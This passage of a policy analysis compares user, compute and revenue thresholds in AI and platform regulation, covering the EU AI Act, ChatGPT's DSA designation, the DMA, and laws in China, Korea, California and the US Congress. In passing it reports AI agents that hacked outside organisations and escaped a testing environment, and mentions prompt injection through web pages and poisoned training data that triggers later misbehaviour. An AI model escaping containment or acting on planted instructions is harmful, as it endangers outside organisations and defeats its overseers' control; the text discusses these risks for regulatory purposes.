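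A missing report would distort the count far more. If the homework firm did not report, its three million pupils would be counted as one API user at the cloud company, and the total would be 2,755,000. Users could go uncounted even if every app maker obeyed the rules. If only hosts with at least 5,000 users had to report, and a thousand apps with 4,000 users each ran on the same model, the count would miss four million people. The gap would be small if a few large hosts served nearly everyone, but the regulator would not yet know whether they did.

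The result also depends on what counts as one model. Röttger and colleagues would count each version separately, while the European Commission treats all versions that a developer makes from the same large pre-training run as one model. If users in the example were split evenly between two versions, counting them separately would give each fewer than 2.9 million users, and neither would reach the trigger. Under the Commission's approach, they would be one model with 5,755,000 users. That approach is better for this purpose because a developer could otherwise reset its count by releasing an update. However, it adds another way to count people twice, since someone who switches versions mid-month might appear under both.

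The bigger difficulty is that the Act may not permit a reporting duty like this, a question Röttger and colleagues leave open. According to the European Commission, the rules on general-purpose models apply only to the provider as the Act defines it, which in the example is only the developer. The Commission can update the criteria in Annex XIII, but it is hard to see how that would allow it to demand monthly figures from hundreds of other companies. Without new legislation, it would probably have to rely on voluntary reports, and the homework firm would have little reason to submit them.

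### Would the label help?

Even with a perfect count of users, a model covered for its popularity would face duties that legislators wrote mainly for powerful models. Röttger and colleagues checked this against the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice, which describes how developers can meet their obligations. The four risks the draft singled out all came from frontier capabilities. It listed discrimination and harm to democratic processes only as further risks that a developer might consider. Some duties, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, would not help the users of a biased chatbot. But most were general enough to be useful. For example, a developer could test for bias as part of its risk assessment.

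Röttger and colleagues also have doubts about a reach criterion, which could burden more companies and dilute the Act's focus on what some people consider the most critical risks, those from frontier capabilities. Rules about bias could also make the law more contentious where people see bias as a political matter rather than a safety problem. The regulator would need experts on social effects as well as on weapons and cyberattacks. Röttger and colleagues take no position on whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

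How many more companies a user threshold would burden depends heavily on where it is set. If it is in the millions and a few models have most of the users, it would add only a handful of models, some of them already above 10^25 operations. The demand on the regulator's staff is harder to avoid, because even one popular chatbot would require people who can judge whether its answers about an election are slanted, and someone will accuse them of taking sides whatever they decide.

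### What the Commission has done so far

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model because of its reach. It has also put off clarifying the criteria. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February, citing an internal document, that the Commission had "de-prioritized" the rules on designating models with systemic risk.

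The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act in July 2026. It changed Annexes I and VIII and added an unrelated Annex XIV, but did not change Annex XIII. It kept the Commission's power to update Annex XIII through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months (or six, if either extends the period). The Commission could therefore replace the 10,000 figure, or add a threshold for end-users, without asking legislators to amend the Act.

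The European Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (European Commission, 2026) describes the systemic-risk duties as covering "the most advanced" models, which is closer to the narrow reading. It also mentions that the scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to a designation, had only recently met for the first time.

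Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission notes that this extension can also cover a new release from the same pre-training run as one of those models. A reach criterion could extend the Act's coverage to ageing models with huge audiences, but these are also the models most likely to benefit from the delay.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. This first test of enforcement does not concern reach, because the open question is whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment, which can happen before the model has any customers.

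## User counts in EU platform law and the designation of ChatGPT

The European Commission does not appear to have used the AI Act's reach criterion yet, but on 31 August 2026 it put ChatGPT under heavier rules because of its user numbers. It used a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online services that carry other people's content, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Legislators finished the DSA in 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and did not write it with chatbots in mind. Most of the argument about ChatGPT has been over what kind of service it is, because nobody doubts that it has enough users.

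### From a published number to new duties

Since 17 February 2023, online platforms and search engines have had to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months. The Commission and national regulators can ask a company how it calculated its figure. If the figure is 45 million or more, the Commission can designate the service as a "very large online platform" or a "very large online search engine". Designation brings extra duties, which apply four months after the Commission notifies the company.

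The threshold is about a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level. A review of how designation has worked, the European Commission's *Application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), found that the population had grown by only 2.7 million. A threshold of this kind goes out of date much more slowly than a compute threshold, because population grows far more slowly than training compute, which quadruples every year.

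A designated service has to:

- assess the systemic risks it creates every year, and also before it launches any function likely to have a critical effect on them
- take measures to reduce those risks
- undergo an independent audit every year
- give approved researchers access to its data
- publish a repository of the advertisements it has shown, including who paid for them and whom they targeted.

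A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

The DSA's systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to children, users' physical and mental health, fundamental rights, elections and public security. A service can pose all of these risks without advanced technology, and the Commission can designate it without first proving that it poses them. A platform or search engine qualifies for designation under the DSA if it has 45 million users, whereas user numbers are only part of an overall assessment under the AI Act.

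When the type of service is clear, designation can be quick. The fashion retailer Shein opened its site to outside sellers in June 2023. It reported 108 million monthly users in February 2024, and the Commission designated it two months later. Enforcement takes longer. PPC Land (2026), an online marketing news site, reports that the Commission designated the marketplace Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks from illegal products.

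A service can also leave the top tier if it stays below 45 million users for a year. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, a pornographic site, in May 2025, and the extra duties lapsed four months later.

### Who counts as a user

The DSA counts anyone who engages with a service at least once in the month. Seeing its content is enough, and no account or purchase is needed. Röttger and colleagues proposed a stricter count for AI models, which would leave out people who tried a model only once.

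The broad definition led to a court case over Zalando, a German online fashion shop. Zalando sells its own stock and lets outside sellers use its site, but only the outside sellers' listings make it an online platform. The Commission counted everyone who used the site, more than 83 million people a month, which put Zalando under the law's strictest rules. Zalando argued for about 30 million, a figure it based on the value of the outside sellers' sales and one that would have exempted it from those rules.

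The EU General Court sided with the Commission. When Zalando and an outside seller offered the same product, shoppers saw a single page for both and learned who the seller was only after a step such as choosing a size (*The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal*, 2025). Zalando could not tell which of its visitors had seen outside sellers' listings, so the Commission could assume that all of them had. Zalando's own estimate was also a poor measure of exposure, because someone who views a listing without buying has still seen it.

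Under the ruling, a company gains nothing by failing to find out how many users it has. Ball and Ramakrishnan worried that triggers based on dangerous properties would discourage developers from looking for them, but this rule gives companies a reason to count their users. The resulting number may still be far too high, because it rests on the assumption that every visitor saw a particular kind of content. That assumption is a rule of evidence, and regulators should not treat it as a measurement.

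Zalando's chief executive complained that the Commission had judged the company by its visitors and other companies by their users, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Zalando also told Euronews (2025) that the lack of a common counting method leads to an "uneven application of the law". The second complaint is stronger, since the companies do the counting and two firms with the same audience could report different numbers. Zalando appealed to the EU's highest court in November 2025. Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Zalando to argue EU court used ‘flawed definition’ in DSA ruling* that the company would also contest who bears the burden of proof.

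Amazon challenged the threshold rule rather than its user count, arguing that the rule violated its fundamental rights. The EU General Court's *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025) notes that Amazon had published a figure above 45 million for its store. The court dismissed that case too, in November 2025. It had already explained in the Zalando judgment that size could matter for a shop because a marketplace with 45 million users can help sell dangerous or illegal products to a significant part of the population.

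Some services cannot count their users precisely. The search engine DuckDuckGo estimates its audience from surveys. DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* gives an estimate of 22.2 million EU users for 30 June 2026, plus or minus 1.6 million. For its chatbot, Duck.ai, the estimate is 0.6 million, plus or minus 618,000. An error that large does not matter so far below the threshold of 45 million users, but it would leave designation to chance for a service close to it.

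### Twenty-one months from threshold to duties

OpenAI publishes a user count only for ChatGPT search, the feature that looks things up on the web. It grew very quickly:

| Six months ending | Average monthly users in the EU | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 |
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

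Search Engine Land reported a figure of 11.2 million for the six months before the first of these periods. The latest count comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page.

OpenAI published the figure of 120.4 million in October 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that, according to a Commission spokesperson, an assessment had begun and the Commission would have to decide case by case whether the DSA applied. The Commission aimed to finish in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. The Commission missed that target by five months. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the case when OpenAI published its next count in late April.

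On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in the DSA's top tier. Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing were already in that category. The Commission also designated the discussion site Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as very large platforms, which brought the number of designated services to 28.

The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* says that the companies have four months from notification to meet the new duties, "i.e. by January 2027". News outlets give earlier dates. Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* and MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) both give the end of November, which must be wrong because it is only three months after the designation. PPC Land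 gives the end of December, which differs from the Commission's date by at most a few days if OpenAI received its notice on 31 August.

The delay between ChatGPT search crossing the threshold of 45 million users and the start of the resulting duties comes to about 21 months. The service's six-month average was 41.3 million at the end of March 2025 and rose by about 79 million over the next six months. At a steady 13 million a month, it would have passed 45 million in early April 2025, though uneven growth could move that date by some weeks. The public learned of this more than six months later, when OpenAI published its next count. The Commission took another ten months to designate the service, and OpenAI then had four months to comply.

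The six-monthly reporting cycle caused most of the wait before October 2025, and the law sets the four months at the end. The ten months in the middle were avoidable in principle. If the Commission had moved as quickly as it did with Shein, the whole process would have taken about a year. Designating the next chatbot with a search function should be faster, now that the Commission has decided how to classify one.

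Even a year's delay is long for a product whose audience nearly tripled in six months. Transformer objected that rules based on user counts take effect too late to catch dangerous abilities, and ChatGPT's timeline supports this. The delay matters less for the risks the DSA covers, many of which build up gradually, but OpenAI still had more than four times the threshold number of users before it owed the Commission its first risk assessment.

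### Search users and everyone else

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. Its announcement names ChatGPT as the designated service, but the published user count covers only search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) calls the 159.1 million search users "only a slice" of ChatGPT's EU audience and says that most people experience it through the chat.

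It is unclear whether the new duties cover ChatGPT's chat function. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, repeats an example from Politico. The DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election. It may not apply if that person then discusses whom to vote for, even though misinformation could easily come up in that conversation.

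The DSA offers a legal route to covering both. It requires a designated company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could be one such system. In its announcement, the Commission also claims the power to investigate "any related system", which suggests that it wants to keep this option. MLex reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two and, if two, whether that leaves gaps.

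Past designations suggest a narrower reading. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. In January 2026 it designated WhatsApp based on the 51.7 million users of Channels, a feature for public broadcasts. But chat and search in ChatGPT are harder to separate than private messages and public broadcasts. A single answer can mix text from a web page with text the model composed from its training, and the user may not notice the difference.

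The Commission's designation applies to the ChatGPT service, not to the model behind it, so it remains in place if OpenAI replaces the model. If another company builds an app on the same model, that app's users do not count towards ChatGPT's total, and the app has no extra DSA duties unless it qualifies in its own right. The homework app with three million pupils would be far too small to qualify. A fault in a popular model could therefore affect a hundred services of which at most one is in the top tier.

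An AI system can also come under the strict rules without a large audience of its own. In October 2025, the Commission said that large AI models could fall under the DSA if a company integrated them into a service that was already designated, according to Agence Europe. In January 2026, it opened an investigation into the social network X's recommender systems and Grok, the chatbot built into X. X's size had already put it in the top tier, so the Commission did not need to count Grok's users.

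Whether the DSA's top tier applies depends on the type of service as well as the number of users. The old chatbot in Case B has 60 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold. But if it never searches the web and gives users no way to publish anything, it may be neither a search engine nor a platform, and then the top tier would not apply however popular it became. Adding web search could bring it in, even if nothing else changed.

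### Is a chatbot a search engine?

The legal argument for the Commission's choice is based on the DSA's definition of a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites". Vermeulen and Lemoine first argued in 2023 that this definition could cover ChatGPT, which was then about to gain access to the web. OpenAI has since built search fully into the product, and people can make ChatGPT their browser's default search engine. In its DSA reports, OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as subject to the basic rules for search engines since 2024, so denying that it runs one would have been awkward.

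Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) compared ChatGPT with designated search engines and platforms and found similarly serious concerns about illegal content, fundamental rights, democracy and public health. Some of the duties on designated services also suit ChatGPT well. Researchers could use the data access rules to study which sources it cites and whether it takes readers away from news sites. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using those rules to study Google's AI-written search summaries. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in Europe in August 2026, so it will have to publish an advertising repository.

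The main argument against classifying ChatGPT as a search engine is that a traditional search engine directs people to pages that others wrote, while a chatbot writes the answer. Rules about how a service ranks web pages hardly apply to an answer written without using them. The classification also makes coverage depend on whether the chatbot looked something up, which is a poor guide to risk. An answer that cites no sources may be harder to check than one that does, but is more likely to fall outside the rules.

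Lorente and Gardhouse would classify ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform. They argue that it is a hosting service under the DSA because it stores what users type and the custom versions of ChatGPT they create. Their argument also requires treating search engines as hosting services, and they consider the law ambiguous on this point. Their case is strongest for custom versions, which users can share with the public, and weaker for private conversations, which are much less like posts on a social network.

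Stan sees a danger that labelling ChatGPT a platform might have given OpenAI legal protection along with its new duties. Platform law generally protects companies from liability for content their users upload, and applying it to a chatbot might imply that the model's answers are somebody else's content.

The Zalando judgment makes this danger look smaller. The court treated Zalando as a platform only for outside sellers' listings, because the information about its own stock came from Zalando. By the same reasoning, the Commission could have treated ChatGPT as a platform for users' custom versions without treating the model's answers as third-party content. The platform label might have covered slightly more of the product, but it would not have settled the status of ordinary conversations either.

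The Commission probably chose the safest option. ChatGPT's search function fits the definition of a search engine and alone has several times the required number of users, so OpenAI would have had little chance of disputing the count as Zalando did. But this choice makes the DSA's coverage of the most popular part of the product depend on an untested reading of "related systems". In its 2025 review, the Commission concluded that the DSA's categories still worked but said that generative AI might force it to reconsider by November 2027, when its next evaluation is due.

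### The heavier test in the Digital Markets Act

The EU has a second law that counts platform users, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). It deals with competition, and its duties fall on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets all of these conditions:

- It had at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and it offers the same service in at least three EU countries.
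- The service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and at least 10,000 business users there a year.
- The service reached both user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

The DMA's extra conditions reflect a different purpose. A free service run by a charity can influence millions of people but has little power over the businesses that depend on it. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, has a designated service under the DSA but falls far below the DMA's financial thresholds. The DMA and the AI Act both use a figure of 10,000 business users, but only the DMA requires those businesses to have been active during the year.

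The three-year condition makes the DMA much slower than the DSA. It prevents a brief surge of popularity from turning a company into a gatekeeper, but it also delays the presumption by years for a fast-growing service. ChatGPT search passed 45 million users in 2025. Even if that year counts in full, the third qualifying year would be 2027, so the presumption could not apply before 2028. The Commission can designate a company sooner, without the presumption, after a market investigation.

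The DMA does not list generative AI among the services it covers, but it does list search engines. Vermeulen and Lemoine therefore think OpenAI's DSA designation makes a later gatekeeper designation more plausible, though they call gatekeeper designation "a heavier test".

For now, OpenAI may gain more from the DMA than it loses. A July 2026 decision may require Google to share its search data with web-searching chatbots that count as search engines under the DMA, Search Engine Journal reports. Another order requires Google to help AI rivals such as OpenAI access its services. *Google challenges EU orders to open up to AI, search-engine rivals* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that Google challenged both orders in September, arguing that they would undermine privacy safeguards and cause irreversible harm to European users. If the orders survive, being a search engine will give OpenAI access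 to valuable data as well as subject it to annual audits.

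## User and revenue tests in AI laws outside the EU

Legislators outside the EU have also tied duties to user numbers, usually with much lower thresholds than the 45 million in EU platform law. China, South Korea and California each do this for a narrow purpose. American laws on the most advanced models combine a compute threshold with tests of a company's revenue or spending, and rarely include a user threshold.

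| Law | What the test measures | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|
| China's measures on human-like AI services | 1 million registered users, or 100,000 monthly active users | Repeat the safety assessment it made at launch |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 1 million daily users, or 1 trillion won in total yearly revenue, or 10 billion won in yearly revenue from AI services | Appoint a representative in South Korea, if it has no address there |
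| California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | More than 1 million monthly visitors or users | Mark the images, video and audio its system makes, and offer a free tool to detect them |

The user thresholds cover different periods, so they are less similar than they look. If the average user opens an app on six days out of thirty, a million daily users means about five million monthly users, which is 50 times China's threshold of 100,000 monthly active users. China's threshold is also low relative to its population, at about one person in 14,000, compared with one in ten under the EU's Digital Services Act.

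### A second look, a local contact and a watermark

China's measures took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users, such as companion chatbots, so a coding assistant with 50 million users could fall outside them. A provider must assess the safety of its service at launch and again when it passes either user threshold.

This design avoids the main objection to user counts, that they come too late, because every covered service is assessed once before it has any users. The count only determines when the service is assessed again. The second assessment can also examine things nobody could know at launch. For example, a December 2025 draft from the Cyberspace Administration of China listed how long people used a service, how old they were, and how the provider had dealt with users at risk.

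Having two alternative counts also helps, because a test of registrations alone would miss an app with 150,000 registered users, 100,000 of whom talk to it every month. Such loyal users may be the most at risk of becoming dependent on it. But registrations accumulate even when people leave, so an app that a million people tried and 20,000 still use would need another assessment for little benefit.

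South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. A foreign company that passes any one of its three user and revenue tests must name a representative in the country to deal with the government. The two revenue thresholds are worth roughly $700 million and $7 million, and the higher one could cover a huge foreign manufacturer whose AI has hardly any Korean users. This would be a serious flaw if the tests triggered heavy duties, but the manufacturer only has to appoint a local representative. The Act's safety duties depend partly on training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Korea therefore roughly follows the advice of Bommasani and colleagues to match the measure to the purpose, since it uses users and revenue to decide which companies officials must be able to reach, and compute to decide which models might be dangerous.

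California passed SB 942 in 2024 to take effect in January 2026, but an amendment, AB 853, moved the start to 2 August 2026. The million users in the law's original test don't have to be Californians, as long as the system is publicly accessible in the state. AB 853 also added a second user test from 2027, under which social networks, search engines and similar platforms with more than 2 million monthly users must let people see the marks that AI systems leave in content. The marking duty does not cover text, so the company in Case B, with its 60 million users, would not have to mark its chatbot's output if the chatbot produces only text.

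Size thresholds work worst when the people lawmakers are worried about can choose a small provider, so a user threshold is an awkward fit for a duty to mark synthetic images. It makes sense for preventing accidental confusion, since most synthetic images will come from a few large services. But someone who wants an unmarked fake can use a generator with 900,000 users, which the law exempts.

Federal law may also weaken SB 942. The Great American AI Act, a federal proposal from June, would have overridden part of it along with the state laws on frontier developers (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

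### Why regulate the company?

Unlike a user count, a financial test can measure an AI company's size before it releases anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest argument for such a test, with $1 billion a year in research spending as an example trigger.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main analogy is with banks. American law regulates medicines largely product by product, but it regulates banks largely as whole companies, with different rules for different sizes. They attribute this to how the risks can change. A manufacturer can rarely make a drug more dangerous once it is on the market, whereas a bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky.

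They think widely used AI is more like banking. An attacker may find a new way around a chatbot's safeguards, or put instructions on a web page for an AI agent to read. The training data may also contain text, planted by an attacker, that makes the model misbehave only after a certain event. If hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies rely on one system, any of these attacks could cause failures throughout the economy, even if the model could not cause a catastrophe on its own. A company can't rule this out by testing the model once before release, so the regulator has to supervise how the company monitors and repairs its systems.

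This is a good argument for continuing supervision, but it doesn't by itself justify a trigger based on research spending. Banking law uses a bank's assets as a trigger because they roughly indicate how much damage its failure would do. The closest equivalent for AI would be the number of people and businesses that depend on a company's systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan link research spending to this measure by predicting that the companies at the frontier will also build the most widely used systems. That is likely for the largest companies, but the prediction fails in Case B, where an old model has a vast audience and its owner may spend little on research.

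Their other arguments fit a spending trigger better, because they concern risks that arise inside a developer whether or not it has customers. For example, a company might own a highly capable agent from which it has removed dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker model that still has that knowledge. Neither is especially dangerous by itself, but together they might be. A law that covers only models above a certain threshold may leave out the weaker one. A company might also use its own model to trade on the financial markets. The risk would then depend on its trading strategy and staff as well as on the model.

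Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust models, combine them and connect them to other software. If every new model requires a disclosure, the law has to define which of these changes make a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have companies report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities or tendencies they had found, and report separately before any major decision likely to create serious risk, whatever the company called that decision.

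Ball and Ramakrishnan are even more skeptical of regulating particular uses. They cite Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill that would have required impact assessments from businesses using AI in decisions about jobs, insurance and other services. Its definition of a decision was so broad that a small firm advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm helps decide who sees the ad. A spending threshold would exempt that firm. They expected such a threshold to cover roughly five to ten companies in the United States.

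The objection Ball and Ramakrishnan take most seriously is that dangerous abilities could spread. If models well behind the frontier can help people make biological weapons, a rule that covers only the biggest spenders will miss most of the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for how to regulate everyone else. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that the leading companies would still need rules of their own. This reply is fair but incomplete, and it makes the spending trigger one part of a larger system.

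They also expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. That seems right, at least while frontier research remains expensive.

### Compute and money together

No American legislature has adopted a trigger based on spending alone. The state laws and the main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026), keep a compute threshold and its flaws, and use financial tests to decide which developers owe the heavier duties.

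| Law or bill | Compute test | Money test for the heavier duties | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | A similar plan, and up-to-date filings on who owns the company |
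| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | Over 10^26 operations | Over $50 million in revenue **and** at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | A similar plan, a yearly outside audit, and registration |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | Over 10^26 operations | Over $5 billion in revenue **and** at least $10 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

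California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tested whether a developer had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models, but the amended law uses a revenue test instead. Illinois has since adopted a similar law, SB 315, which also requires outside audits of large developers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, all three states use the revenue test only to determine which developers are large, so a developer that passes the compute threshold alone still has some duties.

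The FRONTIER Act works the same way. Any developer that has trained, or started training, a model above the compute threshold must publish a report when it deploys the model. It must also report serious safety incidents to the government within 72 hours. The audit for large developers checks whether a company has followed its own plan, while the assessment for very large developers checks whether the plan is good enough. The assessor must report at least every six months.

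The bill's dollar thresholds are three-year totals, so they are lower than they look. Its spending threshold for large developers averages $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure. A company that spent $200 million, then $300 million, then $600 million would reach the bill's threshold without meeting Ball and Ramakrishnan's test in any of those years. The revenue threshold averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of California's. The bill recalculates the totals every month, so a company can't avoid the thresholds by delaying an invoice until January. It also counts the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, which makes it harder for a developer to avoid the thresholds by splitting itself up.

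The bill's definition of AI spending includes security and evaluation, so in principle a developer just below the $1 billion threshold could stay there by cutting its safety budget. This is probably a minor problem, since few companies will be that close, but excluding safety spending from the total would remove it.

The FRONTIER Act is not yet law, so the thresholds in its July version may change. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced the bill, which became H.R. 9925, on 23 July with sponsors from both parties (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that a month later one sponsor was still pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*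 (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor. On 19 November, Targeted News Service carried an announcement that Representative Lori Trahan had released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow.

The July bill could also affect the state triggers. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, the June draft that would have blocked states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that this block could override all three state laws on frontier developers. The July bill's sponsors also want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

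### What AND and OR do

If a law joins two tests with "and", it covers only companies that pass both, so adding a test this way can only shrink the group. If it joins them with "or", passing either test is enough, so adding a test can only enlarge the group.

The following five companies are invented. The tests are those that the FRONTIER Act uses for large developers.

| Company | Over 10^26 operations | Over $50 million in revenue | At least $1 billion in AI spending | Covered with AND | Covered with OR |
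|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rich laboratory with no sales | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Laboratory that trains very efficiently | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carmaker working on self-driving cars | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Supermarket chain | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The bill joins its tests with AND, so only the leading laboratory counts as a large developer. The other two laboratories are not covered, although both may have highly capable models. If the bill used OR instead, it would cover all five companies, including a supermarket chain that has never trained a model.

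Laws usually pair revenue with another test because revenue doesn't show whether a company develops AI. If a general law let companies qualify on revenue alone, it would cover large businesses such as supermarkets. Requiring companies to meet both a revenue test and a compute test avoids this problem, because the compute test excludes those businesses. Korea can treat revenue as an alternative test because its tests apply only to foreign AI companies and the resulting duty is small.

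A law can also require more than 10^26 operations and either $50 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending. That test would cover the leading laboratory and the one with no sales, but not the carmaker or the supermarket.

The efficient laboratory is harder to cover because it gets the same results as the carmaker on all three tests, so no combination of them can cover one without the other. A law meant to cover only the laboratory would need a better measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text counts only research meant to produce models that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, which would exclude most work on self-driving cars. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on AI of any kind. This breadth matters little while the compute test excludes carmakers, but it would matter a great deal if Congress let spending alone trigger the law.

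The choice between AND and OR also affects when coverage begins and how easily companies can avoid it. With AND, a company isn't covered until it passes its last test, so a developer may cross the compute threshold during training but not earn enough revenue to owe the heavier duties until a year or more later. Those duties then lose the early warning that makes a compute test attractive. With OR, coverage begins with the first test a company passes. An OR rule is also harder to avoid, because a company has to stay below every threshold, while under an AND rule it can stay below whichever one is easiest.

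A legislature should prefer OR if it mostly fears missing a dangerous developer, provided each test is narrow enough to make sense alone. AND is better for one that mostly worries about burdening harmless companies. The FRONTIER Act makes the choice matter less by keeping some duties for every developer above the compute threshold. This is probably its best feature, though it depends on that threshold being in the right place.

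### Thresholds that can only rise

Under the July text, the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase was justified. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

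There are reasonable grounds for letting an official raise the thresholds but not lower them. Inflation gradually lowers a fixed dollar threshold in real terms, and growing training runs push more developers over a fixed compute threshold. Raising the thresholds can correct both. Companies below the thresholds also know that no regulator can suddenly bring them under the law, and anyone who wants wider coverage has to persuade Congress.

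But the power doesn't match the bill's instructions, which require the official to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances are usually a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the official would have no power to cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, even if they found it dangerous.

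This is already a practical problem. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the threshold, so the bill's risk plan would not have to cover them, even if one bigger model made Anthropic a very large developer. The bill departs most clearly from Ball and Ramakrishnan here, because it bases the strictness of its duties on the company but mostly regulates individual models.

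A mistaken increase would also be hard to undo, because that would mean lowering the threshold. A careful official might therefore never raise the thresholds, and the bill would then fail to spare the harmless developers it was meant to. Letting officials lower thresholds too, perhaps with a longer notice period, would solve this. California's yearly review is slower, but it can lead to either increases or reductions.

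### The investors' case for revenue

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants legislators to base thresholds on revenue. It invests in AI start-ups and would benefit from rules that exempt them. Writing for the firm in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that thresholds based on compute or training costs fail to protect what they call "Little Tech".

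Their best point is that a model's cost is hard to determine. One company may do the first stage of training, a second may refine the result and a third may train it to reason. For example, DeepSeek made a model by training Meta's Llama on examples of step-by-step reasoning. By their estimate, the final training run probably cost less than $1,000, but counting all of Meta's and DeepSeek's research behind the model would bring the total closer to $1 billion. They also estimate that as much as 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final run, in experiments, data preparation and failed attempts. A $100 million threshold could therefore cover a start-up that is only trying to keep up.

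Revenue is easier to attribute. A company normally earns it only after releasing something people want, and a company with large revenue can pay lawyers and auditors. Appenzeller and Perault add that software regulation has traditionally dealt with finished applications rather than how programmers build them, and they see a revenue test as continuing that tradition.

The difficulty with costs mainly affects tests based on what a single model cost. Both the FRONTIER Act and Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text avoid most of this difficulty by counting everything a company spends on AI in a given period. The company doesn't have to decide which model a failed experiment belonged to, or find out what Meta spent on Llama.

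Revenue is also less closely tied to AI use than Appenzeller and Perault suggest, because most revenue tests count all of a company's sales, including sales of groceries or cloud storage. Korea's separate test for revenue from AI services comes closer to what they describe, but a company that includes a free chatbot with its other products would have to decide how much of its income came from AI.

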